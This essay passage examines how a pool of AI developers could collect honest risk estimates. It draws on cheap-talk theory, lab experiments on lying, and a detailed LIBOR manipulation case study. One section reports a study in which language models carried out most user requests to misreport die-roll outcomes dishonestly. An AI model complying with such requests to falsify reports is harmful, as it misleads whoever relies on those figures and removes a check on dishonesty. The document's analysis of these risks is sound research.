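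*Aggregation of Expert Opinions* (Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite, 2008) does not assume that anyone knows the experts' biases or that the experts know the truth. In its simplest scheme, the receiver asks each expert what it observed and which action it would prefer. The receiver usually follows the majority of the reported observations. Occasionally, it instead picks one expert at random and compares that expert's reported observation with the majority's. If they match, the receiver takes the action the expert prefers, and otherwise it chooses an action at random. This gives experts a reason to be honest, because an honest report is more likely to match the majority and a lie rarely changes what the majority is.

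In one example, five developers always want a release. Safe and dangerous models are equally common, and each developer's tests are right 95% of the time, with independent errors. A developer whose tests indicate danger can change the majority by lying only if the other four split evenly, which happens 1.35% of the time. Under scrutiny, it would agree with the majority 95% of the time if it were honest and 6% of the time if it lied. To make honesty the better strategy, the pool must use scrutiny in about 13% of its decisions. But the developer picked for scrutiny will almost always get its release, so the pool would release about 13% of the models that its majority had found dangerous.

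The share of decisions that need scrutiny depends heavily on how accurate the tests are. At 99% accuracy, scrutinizing 0.6% of decisions is enough, but at 80% accuracy the share rises to 76%. Gerardi and colleagues also show that less scrutiny is needed as the number of experts grows, even if each knows little, but this doesn't help a body with three founding members.

The receiver also has to commit to decisions it may think are wrong, and an organisation set up to prevent catastrophes could hardly promise to let a lottery decide whether to release a dangerous model. Experts have little reason to gather good information when each has so little influence on the decision. There can also be a second equilibrium in which everyone lies, and developers might prefer it if they all want a release.

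Correlated evidence makes a lone liar easier to catch, because the honest developers agree more often. But developers that rely on the same test can predict one another's results and lie together, and three of them would be a majority of five. They may also all make the same honest mistake, and the scheme would then reward them for agreeing.

### What repetition and reputation add

All of these models describe a single decision, while a pool would meet many times. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, shows that an adviser whose motives are uncertain can become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, but may at some point benefit from using that credibility to deceive. A developer could report honestly on a dozen routine AI models and then distort its estimate for the one on which its market position depends, and its good record would make the others more likely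 to believe the false report.

Concern for her reputation can also make an adviser lie, even when she wants exactly what the receiver wants. In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), the receiver suspects that such an adviser may be biased, which gives her a reason to avoid the advice a biased adviser would give, even when it is correct. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. Sacks's charge of fear-mongering could likewise lead a developer to hide a real danger, because reporting it would seem to confirm the charge.

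Wanting to look accurate doesn't solve the problem either. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) assumes forecasters have no stake in the decision and want only to seem well informed. Suppose everyone starts out expecting a risk of 2%, and a forecaster's own evidence points to 6%. If she gives the two equal weight, her honest forecast is 4%. Since she expects the truth to be about 4%, she would look most skilled if her evidence had pointed there. So she pretends it did and forecasts 3%, halfway between 2% and 4%.

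Once her audience expects this pretence, it stops working, and her forecasts become vaguer instead of biased. Using an earlier model, *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) found that such experts can convey at most two messages, which reveal the direction of their evidence but not its strength. When experts speak in turn, later ones eventually just repeat the consensus.

In a contest where the best forecaster takes the whole prize, forecasters instead exaggerate their differences from the consensus, because being right is worth more when few others are. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite data on forecasters' errors that fit this pattern better than herding. A pool that ranked its members publicly by accuracy might therefore get bolder estimates without making them more honest.

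Reputation is an especially poor incentive for honest reporting about catastrophes. In the 1999 model, experts convey nothing if the audience never learns the outcome. Even if it does, they convey nothing about a yes-or-no event whose prior probability is below a third or above two-thirds, however good their reputation, because saying what everyone already expects is safer whatever the evidence. They would therefore convey nothing about a catastrophe with a prior probability of 2%. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory study by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, which is consistent with the model.

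Experts who privately know their own ability are an exception. The most able will sometimes contradict the general expectation, and their willingness to do so is a sign of ability. A developer with unusually thorough tests might raise a credible alarm this way, provided the pool eventually learns whether it was right.

A developer's track record could take a long time to show whether its estimates are accurate. Suppose a developer reports a risk of 0.4% for each of its releases, and the other developers think the true figure is equally likely to be 0.4% or 4%. After 20 releases without a catastrophe, they should still put a 32% chance on 4%. It would take 63 such releases to reach odds of ten to one in favour of 0.4%. A developer lying about a 4% risk would have a 44% chance of getting through the first 20 without a catastrophe, and if one did occur, the damage to its reputation might matter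 less to it than the other consequences.

### What to ask for

A pool that has only uncheckable estimates should ask for two or three broad categories. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5%, and a developer wants the pool to act as if the risk were half a percentage point lower than it is. This is the case worked above, with the scale multiplied by five. The developer can credibly say only whether the risk is above or below 3.5%.

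The pool can't set the boundary freely. If it defined "low" as below 2% and took reports at face value, a developer with any risk up to 2.75% would report "low". A pool that needs to distinguish a 1.5% risk from a 2.5% risk will have to get that information another way.

The body that pools the assessments should collect them sealed and all at once, so that no developer can follow the consensus, and then let rivals with opposed interests challenge them. A challenge is most useful when the rival has seen the same evidence.

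If the developer behaves as this model assumes, the other developers can infer from a reported risk of 0.4% only that the risk is below 3.5%. They should then act as if it were 1.75%, just as they would if the developer had reported 3%. In experiments, people are more honest than the model predicts, so a precise figure may still carry some information.

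## How far a dislike of lying can be relied on

In laboratory tests of the Crawford–Sobel model, people reveal more than it predicts, though their listeners don't always benefit. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) paired students at UCLA. One student, the sender, saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and told the other, the receiver, what it was, truthfully or not. The receiver then picked an action from 1 to 9. As in the model, the receiver earned most by matching the secret number, while the sender had a known bias, this time towards a higher action. No two students played each other more than once, so nobody had a reputation to protect.

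The table shows how closely the sender's message and the receiver's action followed the secret number. A correlation of 1 means a perfect relationship and 0 means none.

| Sender's bias | Number and message, predicted | Number and message, actual | Number and action, predicted | Number and action, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
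| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

At a bias of 4, the receiver should in theory ignore every message and choose 5. The messages were in fact informative, but receivers trusted them too much, even after 31 rounds of practice. This excess trust benefited the senders, while receivers earned about 66 points a round instead of the roughly 72 they would have earned by always choosing 5.

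When a sender with a bias of 4 said "5", the secret number averaged 3.25. A receiver who believed the message would have aimed 1.75 too high, while one who subtracted the whole bias would have aimed 2.25 too low. The best correction was therefore 1.75, a little under half the bias. A pool could work out such a correction only from past reports whose accuracy it had since learned.

The extra honesty may not come from a dislike of lying. Cai and Wang attribute it to limited strategic reasoning, in which some senders simply tell the truth, some receivers believe them, and others think one or two steps further. Lafky, Lai and Lim explain that each further step removes some, but not all, of the original truthfulness. A company with lawyers and economists can reason more steps ahead than a student in a two-hour session, so it would show less of this kind of honesty.

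Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among Taiwanese subjects. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, got less encouraging results from an experiment closer to a pool, in which two senders with private interests reported to one receiver at the same time. The senders consistently exaggerated, and did so more as the experiment went on.

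### Honesty when nobody can check

Simpler experiments leave less room for strategy. In *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005), Uri Gneezy told only the sender how much two options would pay each player. The sender then told the receiver, truthfully or not, which option would pay the receiver more. When a successful lie gained the sender $1 and cost the receiver $1, 36% of senders lied. When the cost to the receiver rose to $10, only 17% did. When the sender's gain also rose to $10, 52% did.

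Senders therefore weighed the harm to the other player as well as their own gain. In a pool, a developer that understates a risk slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe, with the harm spread over people it will never meet. That prospect probably doesn't restrain anyone as much as harming a single victim in the next room would.

*Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) describes an experiment in which lying had no victim. Students in Zurich rolled a die in private and reported the result. Reporting a 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and reporting a 6 paid nothing. Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but honest students would report each number about 16.7% of the time.

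Among 389 students taking part for the first time, 6.4% reported the roll that paid nothing. Since hardly anyone would lie to earn less, this suggests that about 39% were honest whatever they rolled. Another 35% claimed the full 5 francs, so at most 22% would have claimed the maximum whatever they rolled. Many others told smaller lies, since 27% claimed 4 francs, far more than chance would produce.

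Students became less honest with experience. Among the 111 who took part twice, the share claiming 4 or 5 francs rose from 52% to 77%. This is a bad sign for a pool that meets every few months, although the students never had to face anyone who might later learn the truth.

Meta-analyses confirm that most people pass up some of the money they could make by lying. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies and found that the average participant gave up about three-quarters of the possible gain. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) analysed 558 experiments with about 44,000 choices and estimated that 51% of participants lied in games like Gneezy's, 52% in die-roll tasks and 30% in coin-flip tasks.

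Those averages depend heavily on which experiments researchers happened to run. Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) pointed out in *Meaningless Means #3* that the data included 12 Franciscan nuns, who apparently didn't lie, and 48 versions of a single study that offered participants a chocolate. Counting the chocolate study once would have raised the coin-flip figure from 30% to 35%. Gerlach and his colleagues' figures also come mainly from students in rich countries.

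*The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024) checked 286 statistical tests from 99 of the same articles and estimated that only 38% of the significant results would hold up in exact replications. This most weakens claims about what makes people more or less honest. One such claim was that people report more honestly if they sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Later experiments failed to reproduce it, and the journal retracted the original paper in 2021. A pool should not rely on the layout of its forms to make members honest.

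### Why people hold back

One explanation is that people find it unpleasant to say something false, whoever is listening. On this account, a developer's staff would be as reluctant to misreport a risk estimate that nobody can ever check as one that an auditor will check. *The Aversion to Lying* (2009) describes a bargaining experiment in which people were more reluctant to tell bigger lies. Such reluctance offers little protection when a small lie is enough. In the earlier example with three developers, A only had to lower its estimate from 3% to 2% to obtain a release worth $9bn.

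In the same experiment, participants told the fewest lies when they wrote messages in their own words. A pool could therefore ask for a written explanation with each number, which would also give rivals more to challenge.

A direct dislike of lying doesn't easily explain why so many of the Zurich students claimed 4 francs. If people inflated their result by as much as they could tolerate, some who rolled lower would claim 4, but some who rolled a 4 would claim 5. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi show that under simple versions of this account, no result below the top one should be unusually common.

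The other leading explanation is that people want to be seen as honest. When a report can't be checked, others can judge it only by what it claims, so a liar picks a favourable answer that still looks believable. Claiming 4 francs looks less greedy than claiming 5. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked newcomers to guess what other people had reported, 61% did not expect 4 to be unusually common, so a false claim of 4 would have fooled them.

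This account predicts that a developer will report the lowest risk that others will accept as sincere, rather than zero. If outside evaluators have already put the risk near 3%, a report of 2% may be believed, but 0.2% will look dishonest. A comparison by Gerlach and colleagues fits this prediction. People were about as likely to lie about how many number puzzles they had solved as about die rolls, but they exaggerated much less about the puzzles. Almost nobody could solve all the puzzles, so claiming a perfect score would have looked suspicious.

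In another version of the Zurich experiment, students took their winnings from an envelope of coins and dropped the rest into a box by the door, so the researchers could not tell who had taken what. The students lied about as much as before, though they should have lied more if they cared only about what others thought of them. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that people also want to keep a good opinion of themselves. Abeler and colleagues tested a wide range of explanations with new experiments and concluded that wanting to be honest and wanting to appear honest both matter.

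### What carries over to a company

A company's stakes are far larger than any in these experiments, so even the experiments that varied the reward give little idea of what people will do for $9bn. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the top prize to 15 francs and found no clear change in lying. Gerlach and colleagues looked at 33 studies that randomly assigned people to larger or smaller rewards. Larger rewards increased lying only in games like Gneezy's, where one person advises another. Of the four types of game, these are the most similar to a pool.

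Companies also make decisions in groups. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of 123 results from 10,923 participants, found that groups lied more when the financial incentives were high and when their lies hurt no third party. When groups made repeated decisions, dishonesty in one member tended to accompany dishonesty in the others.

*I Lie? We Lie! Why?* (Kocher, Schudy and Spantig, 2018) compared what people reported alone with what they reported after discussing the task in a small group. People lied more in groups, mainly because of the discussion, in which they gave one another more arguments for lying than for honesty. They did so even when members earned nothing from one another's lies. A committee that meets to agree on a risk estimate could likewise become less honest through discussion, with each member offering a reason why the lower figure is defensible.

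Truthful reports can mislead too. Matthias Sutter (2009) compared individuals with teams in a game like Gneezy's and found that some senders told the truth because they expected the receiver not to believe it. A developer known for exaggerating danger could likewise try to mislead its rivals by reporting a danger accurately.

Employees of real companies can object, resign or talk to a journalist, a safeguard that laboratory groups lack. A lie that twenty people know about is harder to keep secret than a die roll that only one person saw. How much this helps depends on whether the staff know what they believed before the meeting, which they may not have written down.

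Professional culture could make staff more honest or less. In *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014), Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal asked 128 employees of a large bank to report ten coin tosses, each worth up to $20. Employees who had first answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58% of the tosses, compared with 52% among those who had answered questions about everyday life. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant effect. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal replied that banks willing to take part in a replication may not be typical. The evidence is too weak for a designer to predict how working at an AI company affects staff honesty.

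A more serious difference is that a student who rolls a 2 knows it was a 2, while a developer's staff don't know the risk of catastrophe in that way and can skew the estimate without feeling that they are lying. The Zurich researchers deliberately gave their students a similar excuse by letting them roll the die several times, although only the first roll counted. They thought students might find it easier to report a false number if it had really come up on a later roll.

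An AI developer can do the same with its tests. Suppose A's honest estimate is 3%, and each run of its assessment gives a figure that is normally distributed around 3% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If A runs the assessment five times and reports the lowest result, it will report about 1.8% on average, which is below the 2% it needed in the earlier example, even though every run was genuine. A pool can make this harder by deciding in advance which runs count and requiring members to submit all of them.

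### Handing the report to an AI model

A developer may also ask an AI model to draft or review its risk report. This puts some distance between the people who want a low estimate and the report that contains one. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether that distance makes people less honest.

In the first experiment, 597 people could earn up to six cents for each of ten die rolls. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had to let a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

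- About 75% were honest when they had to specify what the machine should report for each roll.
- About 50% were honest when they chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from.
- Only about 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results. With the dial, people could ask for a dishonest result without saying so explicitly. An executive who tells staff or software to "avoid undue pessimism" is doing something similar.

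Written instructions had a smaller effect. When people wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter asked for cheating, and they did so about as often with humans as with machines. A developer that drafts its report by typing requests to a model is closer to this case, while an automated process that revises a report until it scores well on some goal is closer to the dial.

Humans and AI models differed more in how often they obeyed. Human agents often refused to cheat even though they earned more by following instructions. Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of the requests for full cheating, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98%. A junior analyst who is unwilling to change a number makes it harder for a developer to shade its risk assessment, and replacing the analyst with a compliant model removes that obstacle.

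Köbis and colleagues then tried six ways of warning the models against dishonesty. A general reminder about fairness helped less than ending the user's instructions with an explicit ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." Even with this ban, some models sometimes misreported. The ban has to name the particular task, so a pool would need to write one for each kind of figure it collects and check the logs to see that members used it.

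All four models were well out of date by December 2026, and newer ones may refuse more or less often. The findings about people's instructions are more likely to still hold.

Research on how models behave when they have a stake of their own is at an earlier stage. *Truthful AI Advisors* puts an existing language model in the sender's role in a one-round Crawford–Sobel game, without restricting what it can write. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that researchers are still studying whether models copy, amplify or weaken the human tendency to reveal too much and trust too readily. Until they know, a pool has no good reason to adjust a model's report using a correction based on human reports.

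### How much honesty a pool needs

A designer can assume that some people will report honestly without any reward, but should expect less honesty from a committee that has a lot at stake and room for judgement. Whether the reports will be honest enough depends on the decision they inform.

Suppose a new model carries a risk of either 1% or 4%, and the other developers think the two are equally likely. The model's owner knows the true risk and, if honest, reports it. A dishonest owner always reports 1%. The others can therefore believe a report of 4%, but after a report of 1%, the risk they should act on depends on how likely the owner is to be honest. The shares of honest owners in the table come from the die-roll experiments.

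| Share who are honest | Where the share comes from | Chance that the true risk is 4% after a report of 1% | Risk the pool should act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | People reporting their own rolls (Köbis and colleagues) | 5% | 1.1% |
| 75% | People giving a machine exact rules (Köbis and colleagues) | 20% | 1.6% |
| 50% | People choosing examples for a machine (Köbis and colleagues) | 33% | 2.0% |
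| 39% | Students rolling a die in private (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi) | 38% | 2.1% |
| 15% | People setting a machine's goal (Köbis and colleagues) | 46% | 2.4% |

With no report, the pool would put the risk at 2.5%. If its threshold is 2%, a report of 1% justifies release only when at least half of developers in the owner's position would be honest. Nobody has measured that share for companies with billions of dollars at stake. In the two experiments, the honest share was sometimes above half and sometimes below, even with prizes of a few cents or francs.

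## How banks manipulated LIBOR, a pool of self-reported estimates

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was based on a pool of uncheckable estimates. Every working day for decades, large banks each estimated the interest rate at which they could borrow, and an average of the estimates became a benchmark for contracts around the world. Lord Leggatt (2025), in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*, a UK Supreme Court judgment on two traders, cites an official figure of well over $300 trillion for the contracts that used LIBOR.

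Some of those contracts were ordinary loans, with interest at, say, LIBOR plus 2%. Many others were interest rate swaps, in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays LIBOR, both calculated on a sum that never changes hands. The banks that estimated LIBOR also traded these swaps, so they made or lost money whenever LIBOR moved.

### The question and the formula

The British Bankers' Association, a trade group, ran LIBOR. Shortly after 11 each morning, every bank on a panel had to submit "the rate at which it could borrow funds, were it to do so" from other banks by accepting their offers for a loan of reasonable size. It gave a separate rate for each loan length, from overnight to a year, and a bank on several panels did this for each panel's currency.

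This question had no single right answer. Lord Leggatt explains that different lenders offered different rates for different amounts, and that in a quiet market there might be no offers. Submitters, the employees who chose the figures, looked at recent loans, prices in related markets and brokers' predictions. Deutsche Bank's main dollar submitter testified that he used his own spreadsheet on some days, the brokers' figure on others, and sometimes something in between.

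The dollar panel had 16 banks. The association's agent ranked their figures, dropped the four highest and the four lowest, and averaged the remaining eight. A similar benchmark for the euro, EURIBOR, had a panel of at least 40 banks and dropped the top and bottom 15%.

### What dropping the extremes achieved

Suppose the 16 honest figures are 4.00%, 4.02%, 4.04% and so on up to 4.30%. The middle eight run from 4.08% to 4.22% and average 4.15%. Bankers measure changes in basis points, and one basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

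| What the banks report | Published rate | Fall in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| All are honest | 4.15% | none |
| The bank at 4.22% reports 4.14% | 4.14% | 1 |
| The same bank reports 3.90% | 4.13% | 2 |
| The same bank reports 3.00% | 4.13% | 2 |
| The three banks at 4.18–4.22% all report 3.90% | 4.09% | 6 |
| The five banks at 4.14–4.22% all report 3.90% | 4.04% | 11 |
| The same five all report 3.00% | 3.93% | 22 |

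A bank that stays among the middle eight has an eighth of the weight in the average, so moving its figure by 8 basis points moves the average by 1. Once it falls out of the middle, lowering its figure further has no effect. By then, a lower figure from another bank has replaced its original one in the average, which is why one bank can still lower the rate by 2 basis points here.

Traders at Barclays understood that a bank's submission could move LIBOR even if it was excluded from the calculation. In March 2006, one of them asked for a very low figure and added that he would prefer the bank to get "kicked out" of the calculation. He had about $80bn of contracts depending on the three-month rate that day, so each basis point was worth about $2m.

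Trimming works badly against banks that act together. In this example, four banks can lower the average by up to 8 basis points. Five can lower it without limit, because the formula discards only the four lowest figures and includes the fifth in the average, however low it is. If all 16 banks understate by the same amount, the published rate falls by that amount.

Dropping the highest and lowest reports protects a small pool even less, because with three members only the middle report remains. In the earlier example with developers A, B and C, whose honest estimates were 3%, 2.5% and 1.5%, A could still have obtained its release by reporting 2%, which would have lowered the middle report from 2.5% to the 2% threshold.

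### Traders who wanted the rate to move

In June 2012 British and US regulators published findings against Barclays that identified two motives for misreporting. The first was trading profit. The *Final Notice* (2012) from the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, records at least 173 requests from Barclays traders for particular dollar LIBOR figures between January 2005 and May 2009, along with 58 for EURIBOR and 26 for yen LIBOR. At least 14 traders made these requests. In February 2006 the dollar traders sent requests on 16 of the 20 days on which Barclays submitted figures.

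The traders hardly hid what they were doing. One set calendar reminders to ask for low or high figures, and another shouted across the desk to check that no colleague wanted the opposite. The submitters often agreed to these requests. On the morning of the $80bn position, a submitter wrote, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting". The figures are the last two digits of the rate, so he was admitting that his submission was one basis point too low.

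The Financial Services Authority compared 111 of the dollar requests with what Barclays then submitted. About 70% of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14% were not, and the rest were unclear. Some would have been consistent by chance, because the rate moves even without requests, so 70% overstates how often a request changed the submission, and the submitters' replies are better evidence that requests had an effect.

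The direction of the misreporting could differ between loan lengths. On 19 February 2007 one trader asked for a low one-month EURIBOR figure, a high three-month figure and a low six-month figure, and Barclays moved all three as he asked. In the cheap-talk models described earlier, a listener can correct for a bias of known size and direction, but nobody outside Barclays could have known which correction to apply that morning.

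Traders at Barclays also made at least 63 requests to people at other banks, mostly about EURIBOR, hoping they would pass the requests on to their own banks' submitters. Some of these people asked for favours in return. Former colleagues who had moved to other firms also asked for favours, and one promised a bottle of Bollinger.

Bank staff were willing to adjust an estimate even when the gain was small. In November 2005 Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, told a submitter in London that his desk would prefer a higher one-month rate because it was due to receive payments on about $15bn. The submitter put in 4.295% instead of 4.29%. The other seven banks in the middle eight had all reported 4.29%, so the published rate rose to 4.29063%. That would have earned the desk roughly $7,800, a tiny sum for a large bank, and a submission of 4.295% would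 not have looked suspicious.

### Banks that wanted to look sound

The second motive pushed every bank in the same direction. During the financial crisis, a bank that reported a high borrowing cost signaled to the market that other banks thought it might fail. Everyone could see the signal because each bank's figures were published daily along with the average. Banks therefore understated their borrowing costs, a practice known as lowballing.

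Barclays started out higher than most of the panel. In late 2007 journalists began to ask whether it was in trouble, while Barclays itself believed that the other banks' figures were too low. According to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, or CFTC (2012), senior managers told submitters not to stick the bank's "head above the parapet". (The British notice is more cautious. It has less senior managers giving the instructions after senior ones voiced concern, and calls their origin unclear.)

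Barclays' submitters objected. In October 2008, the senior dollar submitter told his supervisor, "I will reluctantly, gradually and artificially get my libors in line" with the other banks. He said openly that these would not be honest prices. Even then, Barclays' figures remained high compared with the rest of the panel, so Barclays, the first bank penalized for lowballing, was probably not the worst offender.

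The average estimate in a pool of AI developers could fall in the same way if the pool published each member's report. Take the five developers from the beginning, who estimate a risk at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5% and will release a model only if the average is below 2.5%. In the first round they report honestly and the average is 3%. Suppose that from then on, without conspiring, any developer whose estimate is above the last published average reports that average instead, to avoid looking worse than its competitors. In the second round the reports are 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3%, which average 2.4%, so they release the model. In the third round the average is 2.04%, and it keeps falling towards 1% in later rounds.

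Barclays's internal controls stopped neither practice. The bank had no specific controls on its LIBOR submissions until December 2009, and its compliance department failed to deal with concerns that staff raised on three occasions in 2007 and 2008. The regulator, the Financial Services Authority, also missed the lowballing. Its internal review later concluded that it should have considered that lowballing was likely. Telephone calls from Barclays in March and April 2008 were among the clearest indications it had. But its staff were preoccupied with the financial crisis, and neither submitting figures to LIBOR nor running it was a regulated activity.

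Barclays paid £59.5m to the British regulator (£85m before a discount for settling early), $200m to the CFTC and $160m to the US Justice Department, a total of about $450m. Other banks later paid too, and by 2022 global banks had paid about $8.5bn in fines and penalties, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2022).

### How the misreporting showed in the data

Economists found signs of trouble in the published figures, but these were hard to interpret. In *Libor Manipulation?* (2012), Rosa Abrantes-Metz and co-authors compared banks' submissions with other borrowing rates and with the price of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults and so cost more when the market thinks default is more likely. They found odd patterns in individual banks' submissions, including figures that bunched together, but no good evidence that the banks had shifted the overall level of LIBOR by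 much.

Bunching alone is weak evidence of manipulation. In Connolly's case, the seven banks that all reported 4.29% may have been describing a calm market. In their 2010 paper *Does the LIBOR Reflect Banks' Borrowing Costs?*, Connan Snider and Thomas Youle explained why the location of the bunches matters. In the example with 16 banks, the bank at 4.22% can get the full 2-point fall by reporting 4.06%, the fourth-lowest figure. Reporting an even lower figure would not reduce the rate further and would raise suspicion. Banks that want to profit from a lower rate should therefore bunch near the edge of the discarded group, while banks that only want to look healthy have no particular reason to stop there. Snider and Youle found bunches near that edge.

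They also found that differences between banks' submissions didn't match differences in their credit default swap prices. Citigroup, for instance, reported lower borrowing costs than Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi at times when insuring against a default by Citigroup cost more. An innocent reason, such as easier access to dollars, might explain one mismatch, but such explanations become less convincing as the mismatches add up.

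In *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement* (2019), Priyank Gandhi and co-authors looked for evidence that banks misreported to profit from their trading positions. They could not see the banks' trading books, so they inferred each bank's exposure from how its share price responded to changes in LIBOR. Between 2001 and 2012, banks' submissions tended to lean in the direction that would profit them, most clearly at the banks that regulators later punished. The pattern disappeared after investigations began in earnest in mid-2010. The timing suggests that the threat of large fines deterred misreporting, although much else was changing in banking at the time.

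None of these methods would have caught Deutsche Bank's half-basis-point manipulation, which investigators found in emails and chat messages. If the traders had spoken to the submitters in person instead, there might not have been enough evidence to bring a case.

### Why the convictions did not last

Proving that a particular person had lied was much harder than fining a bank. In *USA v. Connolly* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the convictions of Connolly and Gavin Black, a Deutsche Bank trader in London. A jury had found both men guilty of fraud in 2018. The court held that the evidence was legally insufficient to show that the submissions were false, though it did not dispute that traders had influenced them.

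The court reasoned that banks had to report a rate at which they could borrow, which is a hypothetical question with a range of true answers. According to Justia's *United States v. Connolly* (2022), the government produced no evidence that Deutsche Bank could not have borrowed its usual amounts at the rates it submitted. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) explains that a figure within the available range was therefore not false, even if the submitter knew of other rates and chose this one to gain an unfair advantage. Regulation Tomorrow's *Not Fair, But Not False* (2022) reports that the court added that the fraud statutes "are not catch-all laws designed to punish all acts of wrongdoing".

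The British cases went wrong at a different point, in the judges' instructions to juries. Tom Hayes, who had traded yen derivatives at UBS and Citigroup, was the first person the UK's Serious Fraud Office prosecuted over LIBOR. He was sentenced to 14 years in prison in 2015, which an appeal court cut to 11. The trial judge had told the jury that a submission that took any account of a trader's or a bank's commercial interests could not, as a matter of law, be honest. Hayes admitted that he had asked for figures that suited his trades, so this instruction left the jury with little to decide. Carlo Palombo, a Barclays trader, was sentenced to four years in 2019 for his part in influencing EURIBOR, after a judge made essentially the same error.

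In July 2025 the Supreme Court quashed both convictions. It held that a submission was honest if the submitter held the stated opinion, and that this was a question of fact for the jury. A jury could treat a trading motive as evidence that the opinion was not genuine, but a judge could not instruct it to do so. The court also held that the definition of LIBOR did not require the cheapest rate, so a bank could select a figure within a range.

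Lord Leggatt wrote that a properly directed jury would have had ample evidence to convict each of Hayes and Palombo, and the court did not find that they had been honest.

The two courts thus applied different tests to LIBOR submissions. Suppose a submitter reports 4.25% believing that nobody would lend to his bank at so low a rate, and it later emerges that one lender would have. Under the American ruling his statement is not false, because the bank could have borrowed at that rate, but under the British ruling it is dishonest, because he didn't believe it. If he instead believes that his bank could borrow anywhere between 4.28% and 4.31%, and picks 4.31% to please a trader, his submission is not a lie under either ruling.

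On 7 October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five more men: Colin Bermingham, Philippe Moryoussef, Jonathan Mathew, Alex Pabon and Jay Merchant. The Criminal Cases Review Commission said it had found nothing to distinguish their cases from those of Hayes and Palombo (*Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders' convictions are quashed*, 2026). Two days later the court quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty. Bittar argued that he had entered his plea on the wrong legal basis, and the court said it would give its reasons later (Harris-Davison, *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*, 2026).

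British prosecutors charged 20 people, and juries acquitted 11. Courts have since overturned eight of the nine convictions, according to updates to the Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025). The remaining conviction is that of Peter Johnson, who pleaded guilty, and the office considers it safe.

The British fine on Barclays was better supported because it did not require proof that any figure was false. The Financial Services Authority fined the bank for letting traders' positions influence its submissions at all, which the definitions did not allow and the emails plainly showed. A pool can similarly bar commercial teams from commenting on risk estimates, a rule that is much easier to enforce than one against reporting the wrong estimate. If a pool asks for an estimate that the developer "could" justify, a developer whose evidence supports anything from 1% to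 4% can answer 1% without lying. The pool should instead ask for the probability that named people actually hold, and have them write it down before they learn what the company would prefer.

### The repairs

Martin Wheatley, a senior British regulator, reviewed LIBOR for the UK government in 2012. His recommendations addressed both motives. Banks would have to support their submissions with records of real transactions, a new administrator would replace the bankers' association, and each bank's figures would stay confidential for three months, so that a high figure would no longer cause alarm the same day. He also wanted to bring LIBOR under regulation and drop the currencies and loan lengths with too little trading behind them. That year Parliament made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give a false or misleading statement for use in setting a benchmark. Prosecutors must still show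 that the statement was false or misleading, which remains difficult when a bank chose its estimate from a plausible range.

The CFTC had already imposed similar duties on Barclays. The bank had to give its own transactions the most weight, block improper contact between traders and submitters, keep its records and arrange audits.

Transactions are a better basis for a benchmark than opinions because trading at a false price costs money. Darrell Duffie and Piotr Dworczak studied how to build a benchmark from transactions in *Robust Benchmark Design*, first circulated in 2014. If manipulators can split a large trade into many small ones unnoticed, the best choice among simple unbiased formulas is an average that weights each trade by its size. Without that weighting, a bank could cheaply move the benchmark by making many tiny trades at a distorted price.

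Rough arithmetic shows how strong this protection is. To raise a size-weighted average by one basis point for three months, a bank has to overpay on its own borrowing by about the cost of one basis point on the whole market. It gains one basis point on its own position, so the manipulation pays only if that position is larger than the market. The trader with $80bn at stake would gain $2m. The manipulation would cost about $25m in a market where banks lend $1 trillion a day, but only $50,000 in one where they lend $2bn, so he would profit only in the smaller market.

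(Real trades are not a complete defence, because an accomplice on the other side can hand the money back. Barclays' traders sometimes encouraged colleagues to bid or trade at rates that might nudge other banks' EURIBOR submissions.)

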